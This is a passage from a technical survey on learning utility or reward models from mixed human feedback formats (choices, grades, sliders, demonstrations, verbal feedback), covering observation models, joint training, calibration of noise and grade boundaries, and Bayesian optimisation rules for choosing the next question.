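and training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, since otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, one version predicted preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best alternative, which is notable because one of the alternatives used the numerical score gaps directly. When a language model answered the questions about strength, only the quality of the generated text improved. No people answered these questions, so the experiments do not show how reliably raters can compare two preferences.

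A few such answers would not show how much the medical correction is worth in the example of the three prompts. It is the largest of the three improvements whether it is worth 100 or 0.3, so the rater would give the same answers in both cases. The developer would need many improvements of intermediate size to compare it with. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of comparisons by strength determine utility except for its zero point and unit.

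## One utility function for every format of feedback

Choices do not determine the level of an item's utility, and grades blur the differences among good items. Payments record magnitudes, but one typing error can do great damage. A developer can combine these formats with a *format-agnostic learner*, which keeps a single utility function and gives each format its own observation model. To add a format, the developer writes one formula for its observation model and leaves the utility function unchanged.

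### The algorithm

The utility function f takes an item and returns a number. It can be a neural network or a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions in which any finite set of utilities has a joint normal distribution. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) presents nine models of preferences and choices that all use a Gaussian process but differ in their likelihood, or observation model. Benavoli and Azzimonti add that the same likelihoods work with other kinds of utility function.

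For choices, grades and sliders together, the procedure is:

1. Store each answer with its format, its rater and everything the rater saw.
2. Compute the utility u = f(item) of every item in a batch of answers.
3. Compute the probability of each recorded answer under the observation model for its format:
   - choice of i over j: P = σ(u(i) − u(j))
   - grade k for item i: P = σ(β · (u(i) − b(k−1))) − σ(β · (u(i) − b(k)))
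   - slider position m for i against j: P = Φ((m + h − d/s) / τ) − Φ((m − h − d/s) / τ), where d = u(i) − u(j)
4. Add up the losses: L = −Σ log P(choices) − Σ log P(grades) − Σ log P(slider answers).
5. Take a gradient step that changes both the utility function and the parameters of the observation models.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the loss on held-out answers stops falling, then give f alone to the optimiser.

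In the grade formula, β is the accuracy of grades relative to choices, and the boundaries b are specific to the rater who gave the grade. In the slider formula, h is half the distance between neighbouring positions, τ is the noise and s is the rater's saturation level. The two end positions cover everything beyond them, so the first term is 1 at the right end and the second is 0 at the left end. Wilde and colleagues instead cut off the gap before adding noise. Gradient descent would then get no signal from a pair whose estimated gap was already past the cut-off.

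The developer keeps the accuracy of choices at 1, which sets the unit of utility. The developer also has to fix one boundary or penalise large utilities to set the zero point.

Adding the losses is correct if the answers are independent given the utilities, because their joint probability is then the product of their separate probabilities. Several answers from one rater in a bad mood violate this assumption, and the sum then overstates how much information they provide about the utilities.

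### One update with a choice and a grade

Suppose the estimates for the three summaries are already correct, the boundaries between poor, fair and good are at 0.5 and 1.75, and β = 1. A batch contains two answers: a rater chose A over B, and a rater graded B as good. The model gave the choice a probability of 0.62 and the grade a probability of 0.44. With a step size of 0.1, the update is:

| Quantity | Before | Change from the choice | Change from the grade | After |
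|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 2.0 | +0.038 | 0 | 2.038 |
| Utility of B | 1.5 | −0.038 | +0.056 | 1.518 |
| Boundary between fair and good | 1.75 | 0 | −0.056 | 1.694 |

The choice pushes the estimates for A and B apart without changing their sum, while the grade raises the sum. Over many updates, the grade also affects A, which nobody graded. If further good grades raised B's estimate to 2.0, the model would rate A and B equally, and the next choice of A over B would raise A by 0.05 instead of 0.038. Choices therefore carry information about the absolute level from graded items to ungraded ones.

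The boundary falls because a good grade may come from a good summary or a generous rater. The same rater's grades for other items help to separate the two. C stays at 0 because each item in this table has its own utility, but in a neural network C could move as well.

### A network that rates and ranks

Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, trained one network on both grades and pairs. It judges computer-written sentences about restaurants and hotels. For a sentence with grade y, the loss is (u − y)². For a pair in which w beat l, it is

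L = max(0, 1 − (u(w) − u(l)))

which stops pushing once the winner leads by 1.

People gave the grades on a scale from 1 to 6. Dušek and colleagues made the pairs by adding, removing or replacing words at random and labelling the version with fewer errors as better. In their best setting, the pairs raised the correlation with human grades from 0.343 to 0.369, but the average absolute error also rose slightly, from 0.922 to 0.925. They suggest the error rose because the pairs contain no information about the exact grade.

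Neither loss is the negative log of a probability, so the balance between them depends on arbitrary units. If the developer recoded the grades from 1–6 to 10–60, the squared errors would be 100 times as large, but the margin for pairs would still be 1. In the algorithm above, the balance depends on the noise levels, which the developer can estimate from data.

### Turning every answer into an ordering

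A developer can avoid writing several observation models by converting all feedback to one format. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, convert it to partial orderings, which say that some items are better than others and may leave other pairs unranked. Each item in the ordering counts as a choice from a set containing itself and everything below it:

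P = product over items i of exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + Σ exp(u(j)) for all j below i)

For the ordering A, B, C, this is 0.57 × 0.82 × 1 = 0.47.

The researchers proved that if the total loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the learned utilities agree with every ordering, because each factor is then above one half. This guarantee is of little use when answers are noisy, because even the true utilities have a loss of 0.76 on this one ordering, and every further answer adds to the total.

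Brown and colleagues convert thumbs ratings by placing every item with a thumbs-up above every item with a thumbs-down, though they did not test this. The conversion discards the grade boundary, and so the absolute level. Converting to separate pairs also exaggerates the evidence. If a rater gives 50 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, the 100 answers become 2,500 pairs, which are far from independent. The ordering formula exaggerates less because it treats the same answers as 50 choices from sets of 51.

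The researchers tested their method on four simulated tasks with simulated comparisons and demonstrations. It did better than two existing ways of combining these types of feedback on all four, but the best mix of feedback varied by task. Successful demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, adding comparisons helped most on a third, and using every type worked best on the fourth.

The best type of feedback also depends on how many answers the developer can collect. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops to statements that one movement is at least as good as another. With five error-free answers of one type, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, because each one rules out many alternatives. Comparisons left the smallest range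 when answers were unlimited, because they can relate any two movements.

### Treating every answer as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, keep the original answers but explain them all with one formula. The person picks an option c from a set of options, and a function ψ links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for:

P(c) = exp(β · u(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · u(ψ(c′))) for all options c′ in the set

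| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two movements | The movement itself |
| Demonstration | Every movement the person could have shown | The movement itself |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Stopping at that point, or carrying on |

The formula for a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model with accuracy β. When the feedback is praise, the formula compares the praised behaviour with expected behaviour, which acts as a grade boundary.

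The formula makes it easy to add a new kind of feedback, but the developer has to guess any options the person did not see. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the learned reward worse. Suppose a rater expects a summary as good as A and sees B. With β = 1, the rater praises B 38% of the time. If the developer assumes that the rater expected a summary like C, the best fit to that rate gives B a utility of −0.5. This ranks B below C, although B's true utility is 1.5 higher than C's.

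Rating scales with several grades fit the formula poorly. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) describe a rating as a choice among grades that all stand for the same movement. Taken literally, the formula then gives every grade the same probability, however good the movement is. In practice they use squared error instead. A developer who wants to model the probability of each grade therefore still needs something like the ordered-category model.

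### Generalised Bradley–Terry models

For graded comparisons, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, start from how a rater would answer if two items were equally good. If q(r) is the probability of answer r in that case, the probability at a gap of d is

P(r) = q(r) · exp(r · d) / Z(d)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive r favours the first item. With two equally likely answers coded as +½ and −½, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. (With +1 and −1, it becomes σ(2d), so the coding affects the unit of utility.)

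With five equally likely answers coded from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5, the probabilities for A against B are 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.31. These are close to the probabilities in the earlier example with boundaries between degrees of preference, so the two models would learn much the same from such a scale.

The gradient of the loss has a simple form:

∂L/∂d = (average answer expected at gap d) − r

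For a continuous slider from −1 to +1 with all positions equally likely at d = 0, the expected answer is coth(d) − 1/d, where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. This gives 0.16 for A against B and 0.54 for A against C. If a rater answers 0.6 for A against B, the fitted gap widens with a force of 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44.

Fageot and colleagues proved that with a Gaussian prior on the utilities, every such model has a single best fit, and a stronger answer in an item's favour always raises that item's score. They also proved that bounded answers limit how much one new or altered comparison can change the scores. For answers between −1 and +1 and a prior variance of 1, the Euclidean distance between the old and new scores is at most about 5.7. This bound is loose, but with Gaussian noise and unbounded answers there is no limit.

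A developer can add the losses for two-way and finer comparisons and still have a single best fit, because a sum of convex functions is convex. This guarantee holds when fitting a separate score for each item, but not when fitting the weights of a neural network.

Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos to decide which ones the site should recommend more often, uses a model from this family with 21 possible answers. In a simulation with 500 items, the error fell as the number of possible answers grew and approached the error of a continuous scale. The developers chose 21 as a compromise between precision and a manageable number of options.

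### A shared encoder that reports uncertainty

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine choices, ratings, demonstrations and stops in one neural network. For each action in a given situation, the network, called an encoder, returns a mean reward and a variance. Training draws random rewards from these distributions and computes the probability of every answer from them. It maximises

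Σ over formats of the average log P(answers) − λ · KL

where KL measures how far the distributions have moved from a standard normal prior and λ is a weight. Ratings use the ordered-category model with learned boundaries. For demonstrations and stops, a second network estimates the long-term value of each action, and an extra term keeps its estimates consistent with the rewards.

The developer does not have to weight the formats by hand, but still has to tune the weights of the prior and consistency terms. On small grid worlds, training took under 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a standard sampling method. Training is fast partly because the encoder treats uncertainty about each reward as independent of the others. Unlike a Gaussian process, the encoder therefore cannot represent that the gap between A and B is well known but their level is not, which is often the case after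 choices.

### Averaging separate models

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of six types of feedback, using ten simulated tasks and 10,000 examples per type. The types were:

- ratings of a movement from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two movements
- demonstrations
- corrections of an imperfect movement
- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

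A program with access to the true reward or to expert behaviour supplied the feedback.

Robots trained using descriptions and group comparisons generally performed best, though demonstrations worked better on a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage over the other types. Added noise reduced the correlation with the true reward more for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons than for those learned from descriptions. But a high correlation did not reliably lead to good behaviour. On a humanoid robot task, some rewards with a low correlation produced nearly expert performance.

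The researchers then averaged the predictions of all six models. On a running task, the average matched the best single feedback type, but on a walking task it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials on the running task, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone, while adding corrections, the weakest type, lowered the results. In those trials, the researchers had to standardise the models' outputs before averaging them because they were on different scales.

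### Joint training

Baur and colleagues compared joint training with this kind of averaging. They scored each trained program on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly optimal. Averaging separate models gave scores of 54.9, 94.1 and 47.3 on three grid worlds and 59.9 on a task of landing a spacecraft. Joint training on all four formats gave 100.0, 100.0 and 95.3 on the grid worlds and 93.5 on the landing task.

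Joint training therefore used the answers better than averaging did. Whether a developer should collect several formats is a separate question, because a combined dataset is usually larger. In the first three results columns below, each format has its own full set of answers, so "both" has twice as many as either format alone. In the last three, the total number of answers is the same whether one format is used or both.

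| Task | Choices | Ratings | Both | Choices, equal total | Ratings, equal total | Both, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 91.9 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 80.0 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 74.4 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
| Balancing a pole | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
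| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 56.6 | 73.3 | 47.5 | 56.6 | 41.2 |

Using both formats did better than either alone on four of the six tasks when the combined data had twice as many answers. When the total number of answers was equal, it led on only two tasks, by 3.3 points and 1.0 point, and the standard errors on those tasks were between 5 and 12 points. These results support using both choices and ratings when a developer already has them, but give no reason to split a fixed number of answers between the two for the sake of variety.

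The comparisons are noisy. On the pendulum task, choices alone scored 74.4 with 256 answers but 98.3 with only 64, so chance and tuning clearly matter. All the feedback was simulated, and the scores measure behaviour, which often doesn't depend on the absolute level of reward. A developer who needs to know whether the best item is acceptable would have more reason to add ratings.

### Noise levels and grade boundaries

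With a single format, the noise level only sets the unit of utility, but with several formats, their relative noise levels determine how much weight each format gets. Suppose a slider has s = 2 and a true noise of 0.35, but the developer assumes 0.1. A typical error of 0.35 then pushes the gap in utility with a force of about 17.5 instead of the correct 1.4. A choice never pushes with a force above 1, so the slider's errors would outweigh the choices.

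Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this problem with demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They estimated a separate accuracy for each format by asking for answers about rewards that were already known. With five answers for each of four known rewards, the learner did nearly as well as if it had been given the true accuracy. When simulated people were very noisy, the learner did much worse if it assumed an accuracy of 1.

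They also found that overestimating a rater's accuracy does more harm than underestimating it. If a rater mistakenly picks C over A, the true utilities give that answer a probability of 0.12 when the assumed accuracy is 1, but 0.00005 when it is 5. A learner that assumes 5 will therefore distort the utilities to fit the mistake. Underestimating accuracy still gives good answers too little weight in a joint fit.

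A developer can also estimate relative accuracy without known rewards if raters judge the same items in both formats. If choices alone give a gap of 2.0 between A and C and grades alone give 1.0, then β for grades is about 0.5. To check the estimate, the developer compares predicted and actual answers separately for each format. When the model predicts held-out grades with 90% probability, about 90% of those predictions should be correct. A much lower share means the assumed accuracy is too high.

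Each rater's grade boundaries need the same check. If a rater's held-out grades are consistently lower than predicted, the model has not accounted for that rater's strictness and will underestimate the utility of the items they graded. Ten grades are too few to estimate the four boundaries of a five-step scale well. For raters with little data, the developer can penalise boundaries that lie far from the average rater's.

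### Items in common

As with choices alone, items share a scale only if a chain of answers links them. One way to check is to draw a network with a point for each item and one for each rater's set of boundaries. A choice or slider answer links two items, and a grade links an item to the rater's boundaries. If the network has disconnected parts, the answers do not determine the difference in level between those parts.

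If raters compare A with B and grade only C and D, the utilities of A and B can't be compared with those of C and D. Grading B as well would link the two pairs. But if the accuracy of the grades is also unknown, raters need to both compare and grade at least two items with different utilities, because one shared item isn't enough to determine how many units on the grading scale equal one unit on the comparison scale.

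A neural network scores all items on one scale even when no answers connect them, which hides the problem. A developer can reveal it by training the network several times from different random starting weights. If the gap between the two groups changes from run to run while the gaps within each group stay the same, the answers do not determine the gap between the groups. Stable results are only weak reassurance, since every run might generalise in the same wrong way.

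Dušek and colleagues also trained on two separate datasets, one with human grades and one with human rankings. This did not improve the results, and they suspect that the styles of text were too different. This suggests that sharing a network is not enough when the items have little in common.

### When one format outweighs the others

A format with more data should have more influence if its observation model is right. If the model is wrong, a large dataset can outweigh a smaller and better one. Suppose a developer has a million thumbs ratings, half on long answers and half on short ones, and 10,000 choices between a long answer and a short one. If the true utilities are equal and lie at the grade boundary, the thumbs ratings have a total Fisher information of 62,500 about the effect of length, compared with 2,500 for the choices. If the thumbs ratings are biased towards long answers by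 0.2 units and the choices are unbiased, the joint fit will estimate the utility of long answers to be about 0.19 units higher than that of short ones.

The developer can detect this by training once with the thumbs ratings and once without. If adding them makes predictions of held-out choices worse, the two formats conflict. Reducing the weight of the thumbs ratings would limit the damage, but then the developer is balancing the losses by hand again.

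How a program draws its training batches can also change the balance by accident. If each batch contains 32 choices and 32 thumbs, each of the 10,000 choices counts 100 times as much as each of the million thumbs. To recover the intended sum, the developer has to multiply each format's average loss by its number of answers. Brown and colleagues adjust their batches for a similar reason, since they would want 1,000 comparisons to matter more than one demonstration.

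### When an observation model is wrong

Baur and colleagues deliberately gave the learner wrong observation models. For choices, they simulated raters with an accuracy of 0.01, who guessed almost at random, while the learner assumed an accuracy of 5. They disrupted the other formats in similar ways. The table shows the scores on two of the grid worlds before and after these disruptions.

| Format with the wrong model | That format alone, cliff | All four formats, cliff | That format alone, rare rewards | All four formats, rare rewards |
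|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 59.2 → 46.9 | 100.0 → 90.3 | 80.0 → 20.0 | 100.0 → 90.0 |
| Ratings | 41.1 → 29.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 58.8 → 30.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Stops | 84.1 → 29.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 90.0 → 20.0 | 100.0 → 90.0 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 → 15.0 | 100.0 → 38.1 | 95.0 → 9.9 | 100.0 → 50.0 |

The other formats largely made up for bad choices, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations, even though there was only one demonstration, compared with 64 choices and 64 ratings. A demonstration counts as a choice of action at every step, so one bad demonstration can contribute many wrong choices. The number of pieces of feedback in each format therefore doesn't reliably show which format has the most influence.

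Raters may also apply different standards in different formats. They might reward accuracy when grading one answer but style when choosing between two. Adjusting the noise level or grade boundaries can't correct this, because the two formats then rank the items differently. To test for this, the developer can train the utility function on choices alone, freeze it, and fit only the grade boundaries and noise level to the grades. If this model predicts held-out grades nearly as well as one trained on grades, a single utility function is adequate. If it does much worse even with plenty of choices, the developer can fit a separate utility function for each format, but then has to decide which one the optimiser should maximise.

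## Choosing the next question and its format inside the loop

A learner that accepts several formats still has to decide what to ask next. It can use Bayesian optimisation, a method for maximising a function when each measurement takes a lot of time or effort. Here the function is a person's utility, which the learner measures by asking them questions. The method combines a probabilistic model of utility, usually a Gaussian process, with an *acquisition function* that scores every possible next question, and the learner asks the one with the highest score.

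### What the model keeps track of

A Gaussian process gives each item an estimated utility and a standard deviation, and gives each pair of items a covariance. For two combinations of settings x and x′, a common choice of covariance before any answers is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−½ · Σ (x_d − x′_d)² / ℓ_d²)

where s is the standard deviation of utility and ℓ_d controls how quickly utility can change along setting d. Two photographs that differ only in brightness, by one length ℓ, have a correlation of 0.61. At three lengths the correlation is 0.01. An answer about one photograph therefore also changes the estimates for similar ones, and the learner can find a good setting without trying most of the others.

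If the person answers with a number and the noise is Gaussian, the updated model is still a Gaussian process and can be computed exactly. After a choice, the updated model is no longer a Gaussian process, so the software has to approximate it with one. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that choices also leave the uncertainty about an item high even after the person has seen it, because no answer measures the item directly. A rule that seeks out uncertain items, if it was designed for numerical answers, could therefore keep returning to items the person has already judged.

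### From a number to a choice

One widely used rule, the *knowledge gradient*, scores a question by how much the answer is expected to raise the highest estimated utility. If M is the highest estimate now, the score for asking about a single item x is

KG(x) = average of (highest estimate after the answer) − M

The average covers every number the person might give, and computing it usually requires approximation. A choice has only two possible answers, so the rule becomes

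KG(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁ wins) · M₁ + P(x₂ wins) · M₂ − M

where M₁ and M₂ are the highest estimates after each answer. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for the new estimates. If x₁ wins, the estimate for any item x changes by

(φ(τ) / Φ(τ)) · Cov(u(x), d) / v

where d = u(x₁) − u(x₂), v = √(Var(d) + 1), τ is the expected value of d divided by v, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The 1 under the root is the variance of the noise in the comparison. Items that resemble the winner more than the loser rise, and items that resemble the loser more fall.

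A simpler rule, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), picks the pair with the largest average value of max(u(x₁), u(x₂)). If the person never makes mistakes, this pair is also optimal under the knowledge gradient. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes EUBO as widely used.

Suppose the estimates for three new summaries are D = 1.0, E = 0.9 and F = 0.5, with independent errors whose standard deviations are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both formats.

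| Question | Knowledge gradient | EUBO |
|---|---|---|
| Score F | 0.100 | |
| Score E | less than 0.001 | |
| Choose between D and F | 0.092 | 1.20 |
| Choose between E and F | 0.074 | 1.14 |
| Choose between D and E | 0 | 1.07 |

F has the lowest estimate, but that estimate is also the least certain and F could turn out to be much the best, so asking about it has the highest value in either format. A choice between D and E has zero value under the knowledge gradient because, even if E wins, D falls only to 0.97 and E rises only to 0.93, so D stays ahead. An extreme score could reverse their order, so scoring E has a small positive value. Several choices between D and E could also reverse it, but the knowledge gradient accounts for only the next answer. EUBO still assigns the pair some value because it ignores the person's errors.

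### Which pairs are worth asking about

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process that takes two settings, rather than one, and predicts the log-odds that the first will be preferred. A setting's score is its average probability of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative.

To explore, González and colleagues chose the pair for which the model was most uncertain about the probability that one item would be preferred, because that uncertainty shrinks as answers accumulate. If the learner instead chose the pair whose outcome was hardest to predict, it would keep asking about two equally good items, since each answer would remain unpredictable however many it had collected. A second rule chose the pair whose next answer was expected to raise the best overall score the most. It was slow to compute and tended to stay close to the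 current favourite.

Their third rule, dueling Thompson sampling, draws a random function from the model's posterior and picks the setting that scores best under it. It then picks the opponent against which the first setting's chance of winning is most uncertain. Early on, the sampled functions differ widely, so the rule explores. Later they become more alike, and it concentrates on the best settings.

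The researchers tested the rules on four standard mathematical functions, with simulated answers and 200 comparisons per run. The third rule consistently performed best. On one function, a method that learned about each setting separately needed about 4,000 comparisons to almost converge, which shows how much the learner gains by sharing information between similar settings. However, these functions had at most two parameters, and modelling pairs doubles the number of inputs. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adapts local search methods to problems with many parameters, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this kind of pair selection to RLHF.

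### Finding the best item or learning the whole function

Rules that search for the best item select few questions about poor ones. This works for someone editing a single photograph, but a reward model has to score whatever the optimiser produces, including items far from the current favourite.

Methods that find equally good settings can differ in how well they learn to rank other settings. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, compared several methods on standard test functions with 30 rounds of simulated answers. On one function, the settings recommended by EUBO and by a version of their own method both fell short of the best by 0.004 on average. But EUBO's model ordered 77.2% of random pairs correctly, compared with 91.7% for the other model. The methods also fitted their models differently, so the choice of questions may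 not explain the whole gap.

Erarslan and colleagues focused mainly on the cost of making the items. If producing an item costs c_p and a comparison costs c_e, comparing two new items costs 2c_p + c_e, whereas comparing one new item with the previous one costs c_p + c_e. When c_p and c_e are equal, the second approach allows 50% more comparisons for the same budget, and it worked best in simulations of that case. Comparing two new items worked better when production costs were low, and comparing each new item with several old ones worked better when they were very high.

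Their method also accepts "can't tell" as an answer, using a threshold like the one for ties, and takes that threshold into account when it picks the next item. EUBO found better settings than the new method when the simulated person could always tell two items apart, but the new method did better once about a tenth of random pairs were too similar for the person to distinguish.

Three people tried the method on a machine that turns powdered ingredients into a plant-based meat substitute. Each new setting took five to ten minutes to produce a sample, which the operator had to judge while it was warm, so the only practical comparison was with the previous sample. After 30 rounds, the first 15 with settings fixed in advance, all three operators were satisfied with the recommended setting. Each then tried one to four times to improve on it by hand, and none preferred the result. The trial shows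 that the method is practical, but it did not compare the method with any other.

### Choosing the format as well as the item

A learner can compare questions in different formats by dividing the value of each by its cost. In the earlier example, a choice between D and F gives more value per unit cost than a score for F if it costs less than 92% as much. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to decide between measuring a design directly and asking an expert which of two designs is better. In simulations, the rule shifted the budget towards whichever source was more cost-effective at each stage. But the direct measurements are physical or computed, not human ratings.

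In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi study how to find the k best items in a large set within a budget. For each question, a person either gives one item a thumbs rating or chooses between two items. Each format has its own accuracy and cost.

The knowledge gradient often gets stuck on this task. Once the current top k are clearly separated from the rest, no single answer can change the selection, so every question is worth zero even if the selection is far from certain. The researchers therefore value a question by how much it reduces the expected size of selection errors. In the simplest version of their rule, the learner sets a threshold q that k items are expected to exceed, and computes

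L = Σ E[max(q − u(i), 0)] over selected items + Σ E[max(u(i) − q, 0)] over the others

The first sum measures how far selected items may fall below the threshold, and the second how far rejected items may rise above it. When the task is to pick the best of D, E and F, the threshold is about 1.03. D contributes 0.10 to the loss, E 0.03 and F 0.19, so most of the risk comes from wrongly rejecting F. The learner then asks the question with the largest expected reduction in L per unit of cost, assuming the answer will reduce the uncertainty in the estimates without changing their values. Asking for a choice between D and E now has some value, because it would reduce the uncertainty about both even though D would stay ahead.

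### Why learning the average is useless for selection

This version of the rule wrongly favours ratings. Suppose A is known to be exactly 0.5 better than B, but their common level is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1. A is certainly the right selection. But with a fixed threshold halfway between the two estimates, the loss is 0.57, because both items could lie well above the threshold or well below it. Rating either item would reduce this loss by revealing more about the common level, whereas a pairwise choice would not, because the gap is already known. The learner would therefore request ratings that cannot affect the selection.

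The researchers fixed this by letting the threshold move with the utilities:

threshold = q + Σ b(i) · (u(i) − estimate of u(i))

The weights b(i) add up to 1, so if every utility rises by 10, the threshold rises by 10 too and the loss stays the same. With the moving threshold, the loss for A and B is zero and neither question has any value. The weights are largest for items likely to lie near the cut-off, so the threshold follows the items that matter most for the selection. The moving threshold suits a developer who only wants a ranking, but not one who also needs to know whether the best item is acceptable.

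### Ratings early, choices late

Goldberger and Rudi simulated sets of 10 to 160 items, with a budget equal to four ratings per item. Ratings were correct 75% of the time and choices 85% of the time for randomly drawn items, and a choice used two or three times as much of the budget as a rating. When the task was to select two of 40 items and a choice used three times as much as a rating, the rule used most of the first half of the budget for ratings. It spread them almost evenly at first, then concentrated them on the better items. In the second half, it gradually switched to choices between items near the cut-off.

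Early on, the learner has too little data to pick useful pairs. With 40 items, 90% of random pairs contain neither of the best two, and a choice between two poor items shows which is better without showing that both are poor. Ratings can rule out poor items one at a time. Later, most of the remaining candidates would get a thumbs-up, so pairwise choices separate them better.

The researchers measured the final loss as the difference in total utility between the true best k items and the selected items. Ratings alone gave between 1.34 and 15.9 times the loss of the adaptive mix. Choices alone did about as well as the mix when a choice cost twice as much as a rating. When a choice cost three times as much as a rating, the loss increased by 57% to 167% for choices alone but by only 43% to 88% for the mix, because the mix could replace some choices with ratings.

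A fixed schedule that spent the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on choices was also competitive. The adaptive rule beat it in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%, and the two exceptions could be due to chance. A developer who doesn't want to implement the adaptive rule can therefore get much of the benefit from the fixed schedule, at least at these costs and accuracies.

The full method switches to the knowledge gradient for the last part of the budget, typically a small part, because looking one answer ahead is appropriate when few answers remain. Using the knowledge gradient from the start was worse in 23 of 24 setups, by up to 281%, even though the researchers let it fall back on their own rule whenever it got stuck.

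All the raters were simulated, and the method must be given their accuracy in advance. When the true accuracies were 85% and 90% instead of the assumed 75% and 85%, the loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than when the method used the correct values. A good item got a thumbs-up 97.5% of the time, but the method predicted 84%. It therefore became overconfident about items with several thumbs-up and began comparing them before collecting enough ratings of the others.

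### Six interfaces tested with people

Ou and colleagues tested six interfaces with real users, with 30 people for each combination of interface and task. The interfaces were a slider for one item, a choice between two items, a slider for each of several items, a ranking without ties, a ranking with ties, and a ranking on labelled positions that also shows the distance between items. The researchers recommend the last one.

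Single ratings needed more rounds than pairs in both tasks (p = 0.007 for summaries and p = 0.023 for photographs). Lists took longer per round than pairs in both tasks, but longer per item only with photographs. For photographs, the researchers' fitted model implies about 3.4 seconds per item with pairs and 5.5 seconds with the recommended ranking, a significant difference. Reading probably takes up most of the time with summaries, so the format matters less.

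The main argument for ranking with distances is that it led to higher learned utility, the optimiser's estimate of how much the user likes the results. The table shows how the other interfaces differed from ranking with distances, and positive numbers favour the other interface.

| Interface | Summaries | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | +0.229 (p < 0.001) | −0.170 (p < 0.001) |
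| Ranking without ties | −0.007 (p = 0.78) | −0.061 (p = 0.032) |
| Ranking with ties | −0.024 (p = 0.39) | −0.062 (p = 0.028) |

According to the paper's text, ranking with distances beat all three in both tasks. The figures support this for photographs but not for summaries, where the other two rankings did about as well as ranking with distances and pairs did significantly better. Pairs also led to slightly shorter summaries (p = 0.033), and brevity was one of the aims.

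Even the significant differences are hard to interpret, because pairs and rankings used different versions of EUBO and the scale of a learned utility depends on the model that produced it. The two slider interfaces used another optimiser, and the researchers judged them by the users' own ratings instead of learned utility. The optimiser for all three rankings learned only from the order of the items and discarded ties, so it ignored the distances.

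The questionnaires are not affected by the problem of scale. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between pairs and ranking with distances in either task. When editing photographs, people felt they gave clearer feedback with distances, by 14 points on a 100-point scale. The study therefore gives some support to ranking with distances for images, where people can take in several items at a glance, but no good reason to prefer it to pairs for text.

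### Feedback in words

A person can also explain what they want. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to ask the person questions about the results so far. Based on the replies, the model labelled which result the person would probably prefer in each of up to 64 pairs per round. A Gaussian process learned from these labels, and a standard acquisition function picked the next settings to try. If a car designer says that safety matters most but that any weight below a certain limit is fine, the model can use that one reply to label many pairs.

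The researchers tested this on ten simulated problems, including car design and indoor climate control. One message per round could do better than 8 to 16 pairwise choices or exact utility scores. The advantage was greatest in the first few rounds, and the other formats caught up as answers accumulated. Asking the language model to score each result directly worked less well than asking it to label pairs.

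A second language model played the user instead of a person. It worked from a written description of the true utility function, so it could state its priorities far more explicitly than most people could. The comparison also counted messages and choices without measuring the effort each takes. Because all the labels come from the same few messages, one misunderstanding can make many of them wrong in the same direction. The Gaussian process treats the errors as independent, so it would become more confident in the mistake with every such label.

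## Language models trained on ratings, choices and graded preferences

In most of those experiments, the simulated people used the same utilities whatever format they answered in. Real raters may apply different standards in different formats, so a fair comparison needs people to judge the same answers in every format. Few datasets for language models allow this. For example, the main KTO experiments derived their thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from pairwise choices, and Whitfill and Slocum collected payments and choices but no ratings.

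### The same answers, rated and compared

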